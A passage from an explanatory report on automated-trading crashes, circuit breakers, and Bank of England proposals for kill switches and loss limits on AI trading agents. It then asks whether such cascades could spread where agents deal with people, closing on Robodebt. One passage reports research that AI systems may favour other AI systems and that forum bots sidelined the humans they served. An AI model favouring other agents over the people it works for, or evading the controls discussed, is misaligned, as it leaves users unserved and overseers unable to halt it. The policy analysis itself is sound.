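The index never reached the 13% level, which suggests that reopening didn't cause a rush to sell like the one in China. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges were judging their own system, though, and nobody can observe how prices would have moved without the halts. The four days are also a poor test of the magnet effect before a halt. On three of them the market reached 7% within five minutes of opening, because bad news had arrived overnight, so traders had hardly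 any time to rush to sell before trading stopped.

### What has changed since 2025

EU countries had until September 2025 to adopt a law that lets exchanges halt trading in emergencies as well as after large price moves. Exchanges must also publish how they choose their limits. Each exchange still sets its own limits, so Europe has no direct equivalent of the American market-wide halt.

By 2025, several US exchanges were planning to trade shares almost around the clock, but the price bands covered only the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The crashes in sterling and the yen happened in quiet hours, so longer trading days could increase the need for limits outside that session.

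### What the Bank of England proposes for AI agents

The Bank of England has gone further than most regulators in discussing how to stop AI agents. In April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank was already running simulations to see whether agents would sell together in a crisis, as Bruce reported in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

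In June, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, argued in *Agents of change* (2026) that the existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it is unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. One person could approve each trade if an agent made one an hour, but a firm would need hundreds of people ready if hundreds of agents reacted to the same headline within four minutes.

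She described work with the Bundesbank and the BIS on which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The work could also explore whether to write public goals, such as market stability, into agents' instructions. Another possibility was a guardrail like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She presented this as a question to study, not a plan. Even so, CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* called the speech a potential shift, because the Bank of England had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

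In September the governor, Andrew Bailey, was more cautious about new rules. According to The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026), he wanted developers to test models thoroughly before and after release, and said formal regulation might come later. He also wanted "credible points of intervention" before regulation, as quoted in The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, took this as support for a kill switch, but the phrase could also cover spending limits or a delay before large orders.

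By November, recent incidents had shown how hard it was to control both single agents and groups of them, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also pointed out that agents could cause trouble together even if each one worked as intended. Tests of one model at a time would miss problems of this kind.

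### Who would stop the agents, and what would happen next

Somebody would have to identify a faulty AI model before using a switch to stop it, whereas existing circuit breakers respond to price alone and don't require anyone to decide who is at fault. Knight couldn't identify its own fault in 45 minutes. At the Tokyo Stock Exchange in 2005, staff saw Mizuho's mistaken order almost at once but hesitated to halt trading, and a court later made the exchange pay for the delay. An official who stopped a whole market by mistake could face similar claims from traders who had done nothing wrong.

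It may also be hard to tell which orders come from AI agents. EU rules require firms to record which algorithm made a trading decision, and China's exchanges, under rules that took effect in July 2025, require investors to report program trading before starting it. Neither record necessarily shows whether an order came from a language model. The Bank's committee said a financial institution would also need to know which agent started a transaction, whom it represented and what it had permission to do.

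If the authorities solved both problems and stopped every agent during a crash, they might also stop some market makers. In the US Treasury market in 2014, computer-driven trading firms supplied about 80% of the orders that remained at the best prices. If agents supplied that much of an order book and a switch removed them, each remaining sale might lower the price five times as far. A harmless feedback gain of 0.2 would then become 1, the level at which a fall no longer dies out.

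Stopping the agents would also leave their positions open. Suppose an agent has bought $10 million of futures and is about to sell $10 million of shares as a hedge. If the switch stops it before the sale, a 5% fall in the futures' price would cost its owner $500,000. The authorities could let agents make trades that reduce their risk, but in a crash many of those trades would be sales. They could instead hand the positions to people, who would need to understand them within minutes. Closing all the positions automatically would amount to forced liquidation.

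Members of a panel that advises the Bank of England also warned that a kill switch might stop payments across the financial system by shutting down a system that handles them as well as trading (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). A borrower who couldn't send cash to a lender might then lose a position that was otherwise safe. Some members doubted that AI trading posed any new risk compared with older algorithms. Others replied that AI can respond differently to the same situation each time, which makes a successful test less reassuring.

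Firms also depend on a few AI suppliers, so a supplier could act as an unofficial kill switch. The three largest accounted for 54% of the AI supplier relationships that British financial firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). If one of them withdrew a faulty model, agents at many firms could stop at the same time, even if the firms weren't ready.

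A market-wide switch also works only where somebody controls the whole market. When the futures exchange paused trading in sterling in 2016, sellers kept selling elsewhere. In an interview with IT Brew, the marketing executive Peter Atanasoff imagined a retailer whose agents follow a rule to order a year's stock from China. The surge in demand could push up prices. Those orders would not pass through an exchange, so there would be no central point at which to halt them.

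Limits on each agent avoid many of these problems, because a firm can set them in advance and they don't require anyone to find the cause of a crash. A firm could cap how much an agent may lose and how fast it may sell, and check both in software that the agent can't change. The simulation with 400 agents supports such limits, as long as reaching the loss limit stops the agent from trading rather than making it sell. But no single firm can see how many other agents are about to do the same thing as its own, so the market would still need price bands and market-wide halts.

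There is still some time to test these ideas. In the British survey, only 2% of firms reported using agents with broad autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected to let agents take actions such as executing trades, even counting planned systems. These are percentages of firms, not of money, and the ten firms with the most AI systems had 62% of the systems that the survey classed as highly important. A few large firms could therefore quickly increase the use of autonomous agents.

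## How close these failures came to a global crisis

Calls for a market-wide kill switch rest partly on the belief that automated trading has already nearly caused a disaster. A 2019 article in The Conversation expressed the common worry that a flash crash could soon "bring the global economy to its knees", though it acknowledged that flash crashes had so far passed quickly.

### Four tests

A large fall in share prices doesn't by itself endanger an economy. Money and Banking's *Black Monday* (2017) notes that the collapse of internet shares from 2000 erased $9 trillion of wealth in an economy that produced $10.3 trillion a year. Yet the recession that followed was the mildest in the US since the Second World War. The greater danger is that brokers and dealers who trade with borrowed money can't repay it, so payments stop and banks refuse to lend even to financially sound customers.

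Four tests can separate a threat to the economy from a brief loss for traders: whether the losses lasted, whether they strained lending or settlement (the process by which traders pay what they owe), whether a central bank or government had to step in, and whether output or jobs suffered measurable harm. An episode that came close to a global crisis should meet the first three, but it may not meet the fourth if a rescue prevented the harm.

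| Episode | Size | Duration | Lasting losses | Strain on lending or settlement | Public rescue | Harm to output or jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | Dow down 31% | 4 trading days | Yes | Severe | Yes | Slight |
| August 2007 | Some funds down 5–30% | About a week | For some funds | None traced to the funds | No | None known |
| May 2010 | Dow down about 9% at its lowest | 36 minutes | Small | None known | No | None known |
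| Knight, 2012 | One firm lost over $460 million | 45 minutes | For Knight | None beyond Knight | No, private | None known |
| October 2014 | Ten-year US yield down 0.16 points | 12 minutes | No | None known | No | None known |
| February 2018 | S&P 500 down 4.1%, XIV down 96% | 1 day | For the funds' investors | None known | No | None known |
| October 2025 | Over $19 billion of crypto positions liquidated | 24 hours | For liquidated traders | On crypto exchanges only | No | None known |

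August 2007 is the hardest of these to classify. On 9 August, while the quantitative funds were losing heavily, the European Central Bank lent banks about €95 billion because losses on US mortgages had made them afraid to lend to each other. If Khandani and Lo are right that the first fund sold shares to cover mortgage losses, the credit trouble caused the funds' losses and not the other way round.

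### The Tuesday after the crash of 1987

Only the crash of October 1987 meets the first three tests, and the worst danger came the day after. It arose in the clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of every futures or options trade. When prices move, a clearing house demands cash from the side that has lost, which is known as a margin call, and later passes the money to the side that has gained. The calls go to its members, mostly brokers, who have to pay even if their customers haven't yet paid them.

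On Monday 19 October 1987, members of Chicago's two main clearing houses, one for futures and one for options, had to deposit $3 billion, and they owed about $3 billion more the next morning. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2006) reports that margin calls at the futures clearing house were about ten times their usual size.

Even firms that had lost nothing overall needed to borrow. Suppose a firm lost $100 million on options that day and made $100 million on futures. It had to pay the options clearing house on Monday, but the futures clearing house wouldn't pay it until Tuesday, so it needed to borrow $100 million overnight, at the same time as many other firms.

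The banks were reluctant to provide these loans. For the four banks that handled payments for the futures clearing house, the sums exceeded their lending limits. Brokers normally repaid them by borrowing from banks in New York, and those banks were worried too. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, bankers feared that brokers had hidden losses in other business and that the clearing houses might not collect everything they were owed. Some withdrew credit they had no contractual duty to provide. It was reasonable for one bank to protect itself this way, but sound brokers would have defaulted if every bank had done so.

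Late on Monday, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan asked Leo Melamed of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange whether it would open the next day, and Melamed said he didn't know. The exchange opened after borrowing $100 million from Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that the US government had rescued in 1984 and still mostly owned. According to Money and Banking, Continental also put several hundred million dollars into its subsidiary First Options, the largest firm clearing options trades, against the explicit wishes of the bank's supervisor.

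Then a computer fault disrupted payments between New York and Chicago banks for two and a half hours on Tuesday. Two firms were expecting $1.5 billion from the futures clearing house. Such payments usually arrived by noon, but these didn't arrive until after 3 p.m. Many of the firms' customers had already withdrawn their share of the money. Rumours spread that the clearing house couldn't pay, and some investors refused to buy futures.

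### What the Federal Reserve did

That morning, the Federal Reserve publicly promised cash in a one-sentence statement. It also bought government securities earlier in the day than usual, which gave banks more cash to lend, and the overnight interest rate on loans between banks fell from over 7.5% to about 7%. The Federal Reserve's direct loans to banks rose only briefly, and not by an unusual amount, according to Carlson.

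Persuasion may have mattered more. Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called the heads of large banks and asked them to keep lending. Citicorp's loans to securities firms, usually between $200 million and $400 million, rose to $1.4 billion that Tuesday. The economist Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, argued that the banks must have expected to lose money on such loans, or nobody would have needed to persuade them (quoted in Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*). He concluded in *Clearing and Settlement during the Crash* (1990) that the Federal Reserve had played a vital role in protecting the settlement system.

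No clearing house or major broker defaulted. The Presidential Task Force nevertheless wrote that the strain had "brought the financial system to the brink". It blamed the complexity of the payment arrangements more than any real shortage of capital. It also thought that if prices had kept falling steeply after midday on Tuesday, some market makers might have become unable to borrow and the exchanges might have closed. Carlson worked for the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in showing that its rescue succeeded, but the task force, which was outside the Federal Reserve, reached much the same view.

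### Why the economy kept growing

Share prices didn't recover quickly after the 1987 crash. The Money Illusion's *The 1987 stock market crash; myths and reality* notes that they closed lower on 4 December than on the day of the crash. There was also reason to expect a recession. According to the Minneapolis Fed, share prices had already fallen that far within six months eight times since 1920, and a recession soon followed six of those falls.

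The economy grew after the October 1987 crash. *The Economy in 1988*, a Federal Reserve review, reports that the number of jobs rose by more than 3 million that year and that unemployment was 5.3% at the end of it, the lowest in 14 years. The crash probably still did some harm. Households saved about one percentage point more of their income over the following year, and 104 of the 229 companies that had planned to go public in October 1987 withdrew, according to the Chicago Fed. Strong exports and business investment outweighed these effects.

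Garner (1988), in *Has the stock market crash reduced consumer spending?*, cites earlier research that found share prices have only a modest effect on what people spend. If so, the crash could have caused a deep recession mainly by stopping banks from lending, but the banks kept lending.

### May 2010, and the same crash an hour later

The crash of 6 May 2010 caused small lasting losses compared with the fall in prices. Haldane (2011), the Bank of England's director for financial stability, said in his speech *The race to zero* that US shares lost $1 trillion of market value in half an hour. But hardly anyone sold at the lowest prices. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 were sold within 10% of their 2:40 price, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

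Preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010) allow a rough estimate of what sellers lost. About $656 million of shares traded at prices 10% to 60% lower than before the crash, and the exchanges didn't cancel these trades because the falls were too small. The figures group the trades by size of fall. If the average fall in each group was at the middle of its range, these sellers received about $155 million less than they would have before the crash. Another $37 billion of shares traded at prices down by up to 10%. If those falls averaged 3%, the sellers lost about $1.2 billion more. The total is a little over a thousandth of Haldane's figure, and the buyers gained what the sellers lost.

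The Dow ended the day about 3% down, only slightly lower than just before the crash, so almost all of the sudden fall had been reversed by the time brokers and clearing houses worked out who owed what. The huge rescue that European governments announced that weekend was a response to the Greek debt crisis, not the crash.

In *The Global Financial Markets*, a paper for the British government's review of computer trading, Cliff and Northrop argue that the world "dodged a bullet" through "mere lucky timing". If prices had plunged just before New York closed, they write, Tokyo's traders would have seen a record fall with no explanation, at a time when Greece seemed about to default. Those traders would have sold, and European markets would have followed the next morning.

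A crash late in the trading day could have been worse for other reasons too. Clearing houses and funds use end-of-day prices to calculate margin calls and the value of investors' holdings. Leveraged funds also rebalance near the end of the day. After a 9% fall, a fund with $1 billion that promises twice the market's daily return has to sell $180 million of shares.

But the record fall might not have lasted until Tokyo's share market opened, four hours after New York's closed. The E-mini trades through most of the evening, and in the real crash it recovered in 23 minutes. CME Group (2010) credited this recovery to its automatic five-second pause, which would have worked the same way at 3:50 p.m. The exchange was praising its own safeguard, but the pause was designed for such a fall, so a recovery it caused would not be luck.

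The timing of the crash was also less lucky than it sounds. If such a crash is equally likely at any moment in the six and a half hours of US share trading, the chance that New York would close before most of the recovery is about 5%, because the low would have to come in roughly the last 20 minutes. Bart Chilton of the CFTC worried about a crash in the morning, while European markets were open. US and European trading hours overlap for about two hours, so the chance of a crash in that period is about 30%, but European traders would then have seen the recovery as well as the fall.

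### Crises with other causes

Fast trading did not cause the crises of 1998 and 2008, though people often add them to the record of automated trading. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management relied on models and borrowed heavily. At the start of 1998 it held about $25 of assets for each dollar of its own, mostly in bets that the prices of similar bonds would move closer together over months. After Russia defaulted on its debt that August, many of these prices moved further apart. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a sudden sale of the fund's assets would hurt other firms, so it brought together 14 banks and brokers, which put $3.6 billion into the fund.

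The 2008 crisis meets all four tests. Banks and investors had borrowed heavily to hold securities based on US mortgages, and their models underestimated how many borrowers could default at the same time. Governments had to rescue some of the largest financial companies in the world, and US unemployment rose from 5% to 10% in under two years. The losses built up over months, and a five-second pause in trading could not have restored the value of bad mortgages.

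In March 2020, automated traders played a part in a wider crisis. As the pandemic spread, investors around the world sold US government bonds to raise cash, hedge funds closed positions they had built with borrowed money, and both banks and fast trading firms offered to buy fewer bonds. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of these bonds within weeks, which was a public rescue. But the pandemic was the main cause of the sales, and it also caused the job losses.

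On 5 August 2024 Japan's Nikkei share index fell 12.4%, and it rose 10.2% the next day. The Bank of Japan had just raised interest rates, and weak US employment figures had also alarmed investors. Those who had borrowed yen to buy other assets rushed to close their positions, some through forced liquidation and other automatic sales. The fall was too brief to strain the banks, and no central bank had to provide emergency loans.

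### Whether the absence of a disaster is reassuring

Haldane thought that not knowing what had caused the crash of 2010, or whether it could happen again, was more dangerous than the crash itself. He called the crash "a near miss" in a passage quoted by FinanceFeeds' *This day in history*. He also showed that US shares had moved together more closely from 2005 to 2010 than in the previous 15 years, as high-frequency trading grew. But the later period included the crisis of 2008, which would have made shares move together anyway, and Haldane accepted that other causes were possible.

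Cliff and Northrop give a more general reason for alarm, drawn from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's studies of two space shuttle disasters. Before 2003, pieces of insulating foam had struck the shuttle on 64 missions. The design rules did not allow such strikes, but every one of those crews returned safely, so NASA began to treat the damage as a routine maintenance issue. In 2003 a foam strike destroyed the shuttle Columbia. By this argument, a series of flash crashes that end well is a warning, and the recoveries are little evidence that the next crash will also end well.

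This is a good reason to investigate every flash crash, but it doesn't show how near any of them came to a disaster. A piece of foam could destroy a shuttle by hitting a weaker spot a little harder. To cause a disaster, a flash crash would also have to leave brokers or banks with debts they couldn't pay, and a price that recovers within minutes rarely does that. In May 2010 investors were already frightened about Greece, so that crash doesn't fit the argument in The Conversation's article that flash crashes had been harmless because they happened in calm, rising markets.

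The claim that automated trading "nearly destabilised the global economy" is therefore defensible only for October 1987, and even then it needs qualifying. The American payment and credit system came close to breaking down, and a breakdown could well have spread abroad. But automated selling was only one cause of the crash, and slow payments between clearing houses did much to turn the losses into a threat to the banks. For the other six episodes in the table, nobody has shown how the traders' losses could plausibly have led to unpaid debts large enough to endanger the banking system. Cliff and Northrop come closest with their account of a crash just before the market closes, but it depends on prices failing to recover overnight.

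## The argument from markets to dealings with people

How close any market crash came to a global crisis doesn't affect whether AI systems that deal with people could fail in the same way. A fault that stopped benefit payments to 50,000 people would be serious even if it didn't affect any banks.

### The argument in steps

People put the argument in different ways, but it has four steps:

1. Automated markets failed under four conditions. Programs acted on each other's outputs, they did more than people could review, many of them responded alike, and the traders who normally steadied the market withdrew under stress.
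2. None of these conditions requires prices or numbers.
3. Language-model agents are bringing the same conditions into conversation, shopping, hiring, public services and politics.
4. Similar failures are therefore possible there.

| Condition | Example from markets | Invented example with people |
|---|---|---|
| Programs act on each other's outputs | One stop order triggers another | An employer's agent ranks applications that applicants' agents wrote |
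| More actions than people can review | Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second | An agency's agent decides 5,000 claims a day, and staff can check 400 |
| Similar responses | Quantitative funds sold the same shares in August 2007 | Thousands of voters' assistants repeat the same false report |
| Stabilisers withdraw | Market makers stopped quoting sterling in 2016 | An appeals office stops taking cases because too many people have appealed |

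Suppose the invented agency gets 5% of its decisions wrong, or 250 a day. Staff who check 400 claims at random will find about 20 of these errors.

The argument is right that this kind of feedback doesn't require prices. The feedback gain measures how many further events each event causes, and those events could be rejected applications or angry messages. Programs that trade on news already process human language, and language-model agents also reply to it.

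But past failures don't all fit the list of conditions neatly. Knight's router caused damage without any other firm responding as it did, and Citigroup's sale began with one trader. Share markets also meet all four conditions on ordinary days, when nothing goes wrong. Finding these conditions in hiring or public services therefore shows that a similar failure is possible there, but not that it is likely.

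### Who has made the argument

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, treat the crash of 2010 as a runaway process, which speeds itself up through feedback loops. They compare it to a computer whose programs compete for memory. The computer spends so much time swapping data in and out that it can't finish the work that would free the memory. They expect AI assistants, their users and other software to form a system so complex that people may not foresee such loops. They call for research to find the loops early, and for "circuit-breaker" mechanisms that would let society escape them. They think some runaway processes could be good, since AI systems could help people make discoveries that lead to further discoveries.

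In a 2024 essay, law professor Jonathan Zittrain also compared AI agents with the trading programs of 2010, and stressed that the agents act on goals stated in plain language. This makes them harder to check in advance. Anyone who read the rule "sell 9% of the last minute's volume" could work out what the program would do in a busy market. But a person who tells an agent to find the cheapest flight lets the agent choose the steps, and can't know how many other agents will choose the same ones.

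*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the harms that AI could do to a whole society into six types. The first is harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. The paper gives the crash of 2010 as a real example and adds a fictional one, in which employers use a free prediction tool to check whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. People whom the tool wrongly marks as risky can't find work, and some steal to get by. The police use the same tool and arrest more unemployed people, and the tool learns from news of the arrests.

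This loop has a feedback gain, as a falling market does. Suppose that a fifth of the people whom the tool wrongly marks are later arrested, and that each arrest leads it to mark another 2.5 people who resemble the person arrested. The gain is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, so 100 initial mistakes grow to a total of 100 / (1 − 0.5) = 200. If each arrest led the tool to mark five people, the gain would be 1 and the mistakes would keep spreading until few similar people were left to mark.

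In a second story in the same paper, automated companies trade mostly with one another until shutting them down would do people too much harm. Stories like these show that each step could plausibly lead to the next, but they aren't evidence that the steps will happen.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version of this argument in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They distinguish agents that fail to coordinate on a shared goal, agents that fight over conflicting goals, and agents that cooperate when they should compete. In one of their experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered factual questions about them after each round. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A reader of any one version might easily miss the loss at each step, which was roughly 6%.

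The experiment supports the idea that errors build up when programs work from each other's outputs. But it used GPT-3.5, an old model, which was asked to make changes of style, such as adopting a humorous tone. A newer model told to preserve the facts would probably lose fewer of them. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare, and that they knew of no chaotic dynamics in the leading AI systems.

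Some of these works give people too much credit for ending the 2010 crash. The futures price began to recover soon after an automatic five-second pause, and the exchanges didn't cancel the worst trades until that evening. Yet Critch and Russell write that humans were able to intervene afterwards and reverse the damage, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that human intervention restored stability. The role of the pause matters for AI systems that deal with people, because a job application, for example, doesn't pass through an exchange with an automatic pause.

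*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, imagines a disaster in July 2028 caused by interactions between AI agents that each do what their owners want. After a fault at one internet company, agents move many firms' services to other providers. Those providers' agents mistake the rush for an attack and lock new customers out. Firms switch to their own computers, and the extra demand for electricity leads agents at power companies to impose blackouts. Self-driving cars then stop in the road and block ambulances.

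### Perrow's theory of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied such accidents long before language models existed, starting with the near-meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power plant. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, explain the two properties he thought made a system prone to them. A system has complex interactions when its parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. It has tight coupling when one part's output goes straight into the next, with so little slack that people have no time to step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have serious accidents however well people manage it. He also thought safety devices often add to the danger, because they create new interactions or make people overconfident.

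A system can have one property without the other. A payroll program that sends out 10,000 wrong payments overnight is tightly coupled, but staff will soon understand what happened. A dispute over a building permit can be very complex, but officials can put it aside for a week.

Other researchers have disputed Perrow's pessimism. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar organisations that do dangerous work for years with few accidents, and they attributed this record to habits such as reporting every small failure. Min and Borch point out that most of these organisations are public bodies with little competition. A company racing to release an AI agent has more reason to skimp on safety.

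Min and Borch tested both views on automated trading. They and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions and also spent time inside Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose trading strategies come from machine learning. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both of the firm's undersea cables to the United States. Tyler's programs kept trading because they ran on a server beside the exchange in Illinois, but the staff in London could now monitor them only more slowly. The staff decided that this wasn't good enough and used the kill switch.

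That decision was careful, but it took almost 30 minutes. Staff would probably have moved faster if the trading itself had gone wrong. Still, this firm had done more than most to manage such risks, and Knight's whole failure lasted only 45 minutes.

The study's most useful finding for the argument is that careful firms can make a market less stable, as when many paused trading at once on 6 May 2010. Min and Borch suggest that exchanges could require market makers to stay in the market when prices fall. They note that the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day.

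Perrow's theory is hard to test because he didn't say how often accidents should happen, so a decade without a crash fits it as well as a crash does. It also covers fewer failures than people sometimes assume. Perrow denied that the 2008 financial crisis was the kind of accident it describes, because he blamed wrongdoing by financiers.

If he was right, the main danger from AI agents is the loss of slack, because hiring and public services were already complex. When an application waits on somebody's desk for three days, people have three days to notice that something is wrong. An agent that rejects it within seconds removes that time, even if the agent makes no more mistakes than a person would.

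### How dealings with people differ from markets

| | Markets | Dealings with people | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | One shared price | Many loosely linked signals | Cascades are less likely |
| Speed | Often microseconds | Often hours or days | People have more time to stop a failure |
| Reversal | Exchanges can cancel trades | Beliefs and many decisions last | Harm is harder to undo |
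| Halts | An exchange can stop trading | Usually no central place to stop | Failures are harder to contain |
| Records | Precise records of orders and trades | Patchy measurements | Failures are harder to notice |

Every program in a market receives the same price almost at once, and every sale can change that price for all of them. When an employer turns down an applicant, other employers usually don't find out, so most mistakes should not spread. This protection is weaker where many organisations rely on the same score, as they do in Critch and Russell's story.

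The argument from markets is strongest where dealings with people also involve a price. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes homes whose AI agents buy and sell electricity on an open market. If the price starts to rise, agents and human traders who follow trends buy more and push it higher. Shopping agents could push up the price of flights or concert tickets in the same way.

Conversations and hiring decisions are slow compared with trading, so people usually have time to intervene, but they don't always use it. In 2003 an automated American missile-defence system in Iraq targeted a British plane. Hammond and colleagues report that the operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it, and the system killed both people on board. Staff who trust a hiring tool could similarly leave a fault uncorrected for a year.

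Such harm is often much harder to undo than harm in a market. An agency can restore a benefit it stopped by mistake, but a family that lost its home in the meantime may not get it back. False beliefs can also outlast a correction. Gabriel and colleagues cite research that repeated exposure to a false claim makes people more likely to believe it and more resistant to correction. They also say that researchers haven't settled whether online misinformation shapes political beliefs, and that recent studies found no measurable effect from recommendation algorithms. The case for lasting harm is therefore stronger for decisions about jobs, money and housing than for influence on political beliefs.

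Reversing some changes also takes more than undoing what caused them. Gabriel and colleagues raise this possibility for cooperation between people. Suppose members of an online forum stop trusting one another once 30% of posts are fake, and start again only when the share drops below 10%. If fake posts rise from 29% to 31%, bringing the share back to 29% won't restore trust. A price crash can have lasting effects too, but United Airlines shares recovered seven trading days after an old news story made them fall.

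Nobody can halt hiring or conversation the way an exchange halts trading in a share. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that regulators might need the power to make a developer withdraw a faulty assistant, much as they can order a recall of aircraft. Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses between systems and limits on how many agents can interact. Such measures could work for one company's product or one country's benefits system, but they would do less when a failure involves several models and thousands of separate users. Stopping an agent can also harm the people whose claims it was handling, since they would have to wait.

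Public services have one advantage over markets, which is that a court or a hospital has a duty to stay open, while a market maker can usually leave when trading becomes dangerous. But a court or a hospital may still slow down badly, and a person who waits a year for an appeal may feel as if the court has closed.

The lack of good records may be the most serious difference. Investigators had a record of every E-mini trade in 2010, and people still disagree about the cause of the crash. For hiring, there may be no common record at all. Suppose 50 employers each use the same tool to assess 200 applicants, and a fault makes it wrongly reject 6% of applicants instead of 5%. Each employer then wrongly rejects about 12 people instead of 10. Chance alone typically changes that number by about three, so no employer would notice. Across all 10,000 applicants, wrongful rejections rise from 500 to 600,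 while chance typically changes the total by only about 22. Anyone with the combined figures could see the fault, but perhaps nobody has them. The quantitative funds of 2007 had the same problem, because none could see how many others owned the same shares.

So failures of this kind should be rarer and slower than in markets, but people are more likely to miss them and less able to repair them. Because failures are more likely to be missed, a lack of reported cases is less reassuring than it would be for a stock exchange.

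### Whether people slow a cascade down

One objection is that cascades die out among people because people are slow and varied. A clerk who receives an absurd letter may phone the sender or leave the letter in a drawer, and ten clerks won't all react the same way.

People who check messages could keep errors from multiplying. Suppose each false message leads to 1.6 more if every recipient acts on it, a feedback gain of 1.6. If nobody checks, each round is larger than the last, and 100 false messages lead to about 11,000 new ones in the tenth round after them. If a person reads each message and stops half of the false ones, the gain drops to 0.8, and the original 100 become 500 in total. If two people in turn each stop half, the gain is 0.4 and the total is about 167.

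If a round takes a day instead of a minute, somebody has ten days instead of ten minutes to notice, and old messages may lose their force. But slowness by itself doesn't lower the gain. At a gain of 1.6, that tenth round is equally large either way. Variety and judgement do lower the gain, but people don't always supply them. People were in charge of the mutual funds that sold heavily in October 1987, and Gabriel and colleagues link the lynching of 29 innocent people to false rumours about child kidnappers that circulated on WhatsApp in India.

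The main reply to the objection is that when agents talk to other agents, people are no longer in the chain. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) considers a world in which most people have an assistant to negotiate for them and agents interact far more often than humans could. Competition may bring this about. Gabriel and colleagues imagine two friends whose assistants are choosing a restaurant. One friend prefers Japanese food and the other Italian, and whichever assistant books first gets its owner's choice. Both friends then have a reason to want a faster assistant that doesn't stop to ask them, much as traders pay to be a few microseconds ahead.

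Agents may also come to deal mainly with each other. In Critch and Russell's fictional story about automated companies, the companies prefer automated partners because those close deals faster. Hammond and colleagues cite early research suggesting that AI systems may favour other AI systems, and mention an online forum where bots meant to improve the discussion ended up talking among themselves and sidelining the human members. That episode was harmless, and a preference in tests doesn't prove that companies will let their agents act on it.

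The reply is strongest for work like booking and buying, where both sides gain from speed and a single mistake does little harm. It is weaker where a person has to sign, pay or give evidence. Agents can also provide some damping when they act differently from one another, as identical models did in the mutual-fund experiment. But seeing the same headline can make them act alike, so their differences are not a reliable substitute for people's judgement.

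Organisations are unlikely to remove every human check at once. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that markets took years to hand trading over to fast programs, but the 2010 crash took minutes. In the example of the false messages, removing one of the two checks raises the gain from 0.4 to 0.8, and the messages still die out. An organisation could reasonably conclude that the last check is unnecessary too, but removing it would raise the gain to 1.6, and the messages would multiply.

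## What has been observed where automated systems deal with people

In 2015 the Australian government removed most of the human checks from its search for overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, ran until November 2019 and wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing the government money. It used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it is one of the best-documented cases of a program making mistakes about people faster than anyone could review them.

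### How averaging produced false debts

The size of an Australian benefit depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's pay records often covered a whole year. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains that a program divided this pay evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher, the government asked the person to explain the gap. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), people who couldn't show they had reported their income correctly received a demand for repayment.

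Suppose a woman works from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and earns $2,000 a fortnight, or $26,000 in total. In January she becomes a student. She earns nothing, reports this correctly and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. This made-up benefit would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above $200 a fortnight.

The program divides $26,000 by 26 and gets $1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It then calculates

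overpayment per fortnight = 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $400

Over 13 fortnights this comes to $5,200, and the government could add a 10% penalty. She actually owes nothing.

Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for six months and then studied. Her test case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful.

These errors didn't cancel out, because people mostly claim benefits when they earn little. Spreading a year's pay evenly moves earnings from the fortnights when people were working to the fortnights when they were claiming. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy that among people with earnings, under 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income all year, and no more than 10% did in any group he examined.

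The department had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. Its officers used to examine each file and could ask employers for details. According to the inquiry's figures, reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, officers had reviewed about 20,000 mismatches for each tax year, while the new scheme covered 866,857 from three years. At the old pace, officers would have needed more than 43 years to review them all.

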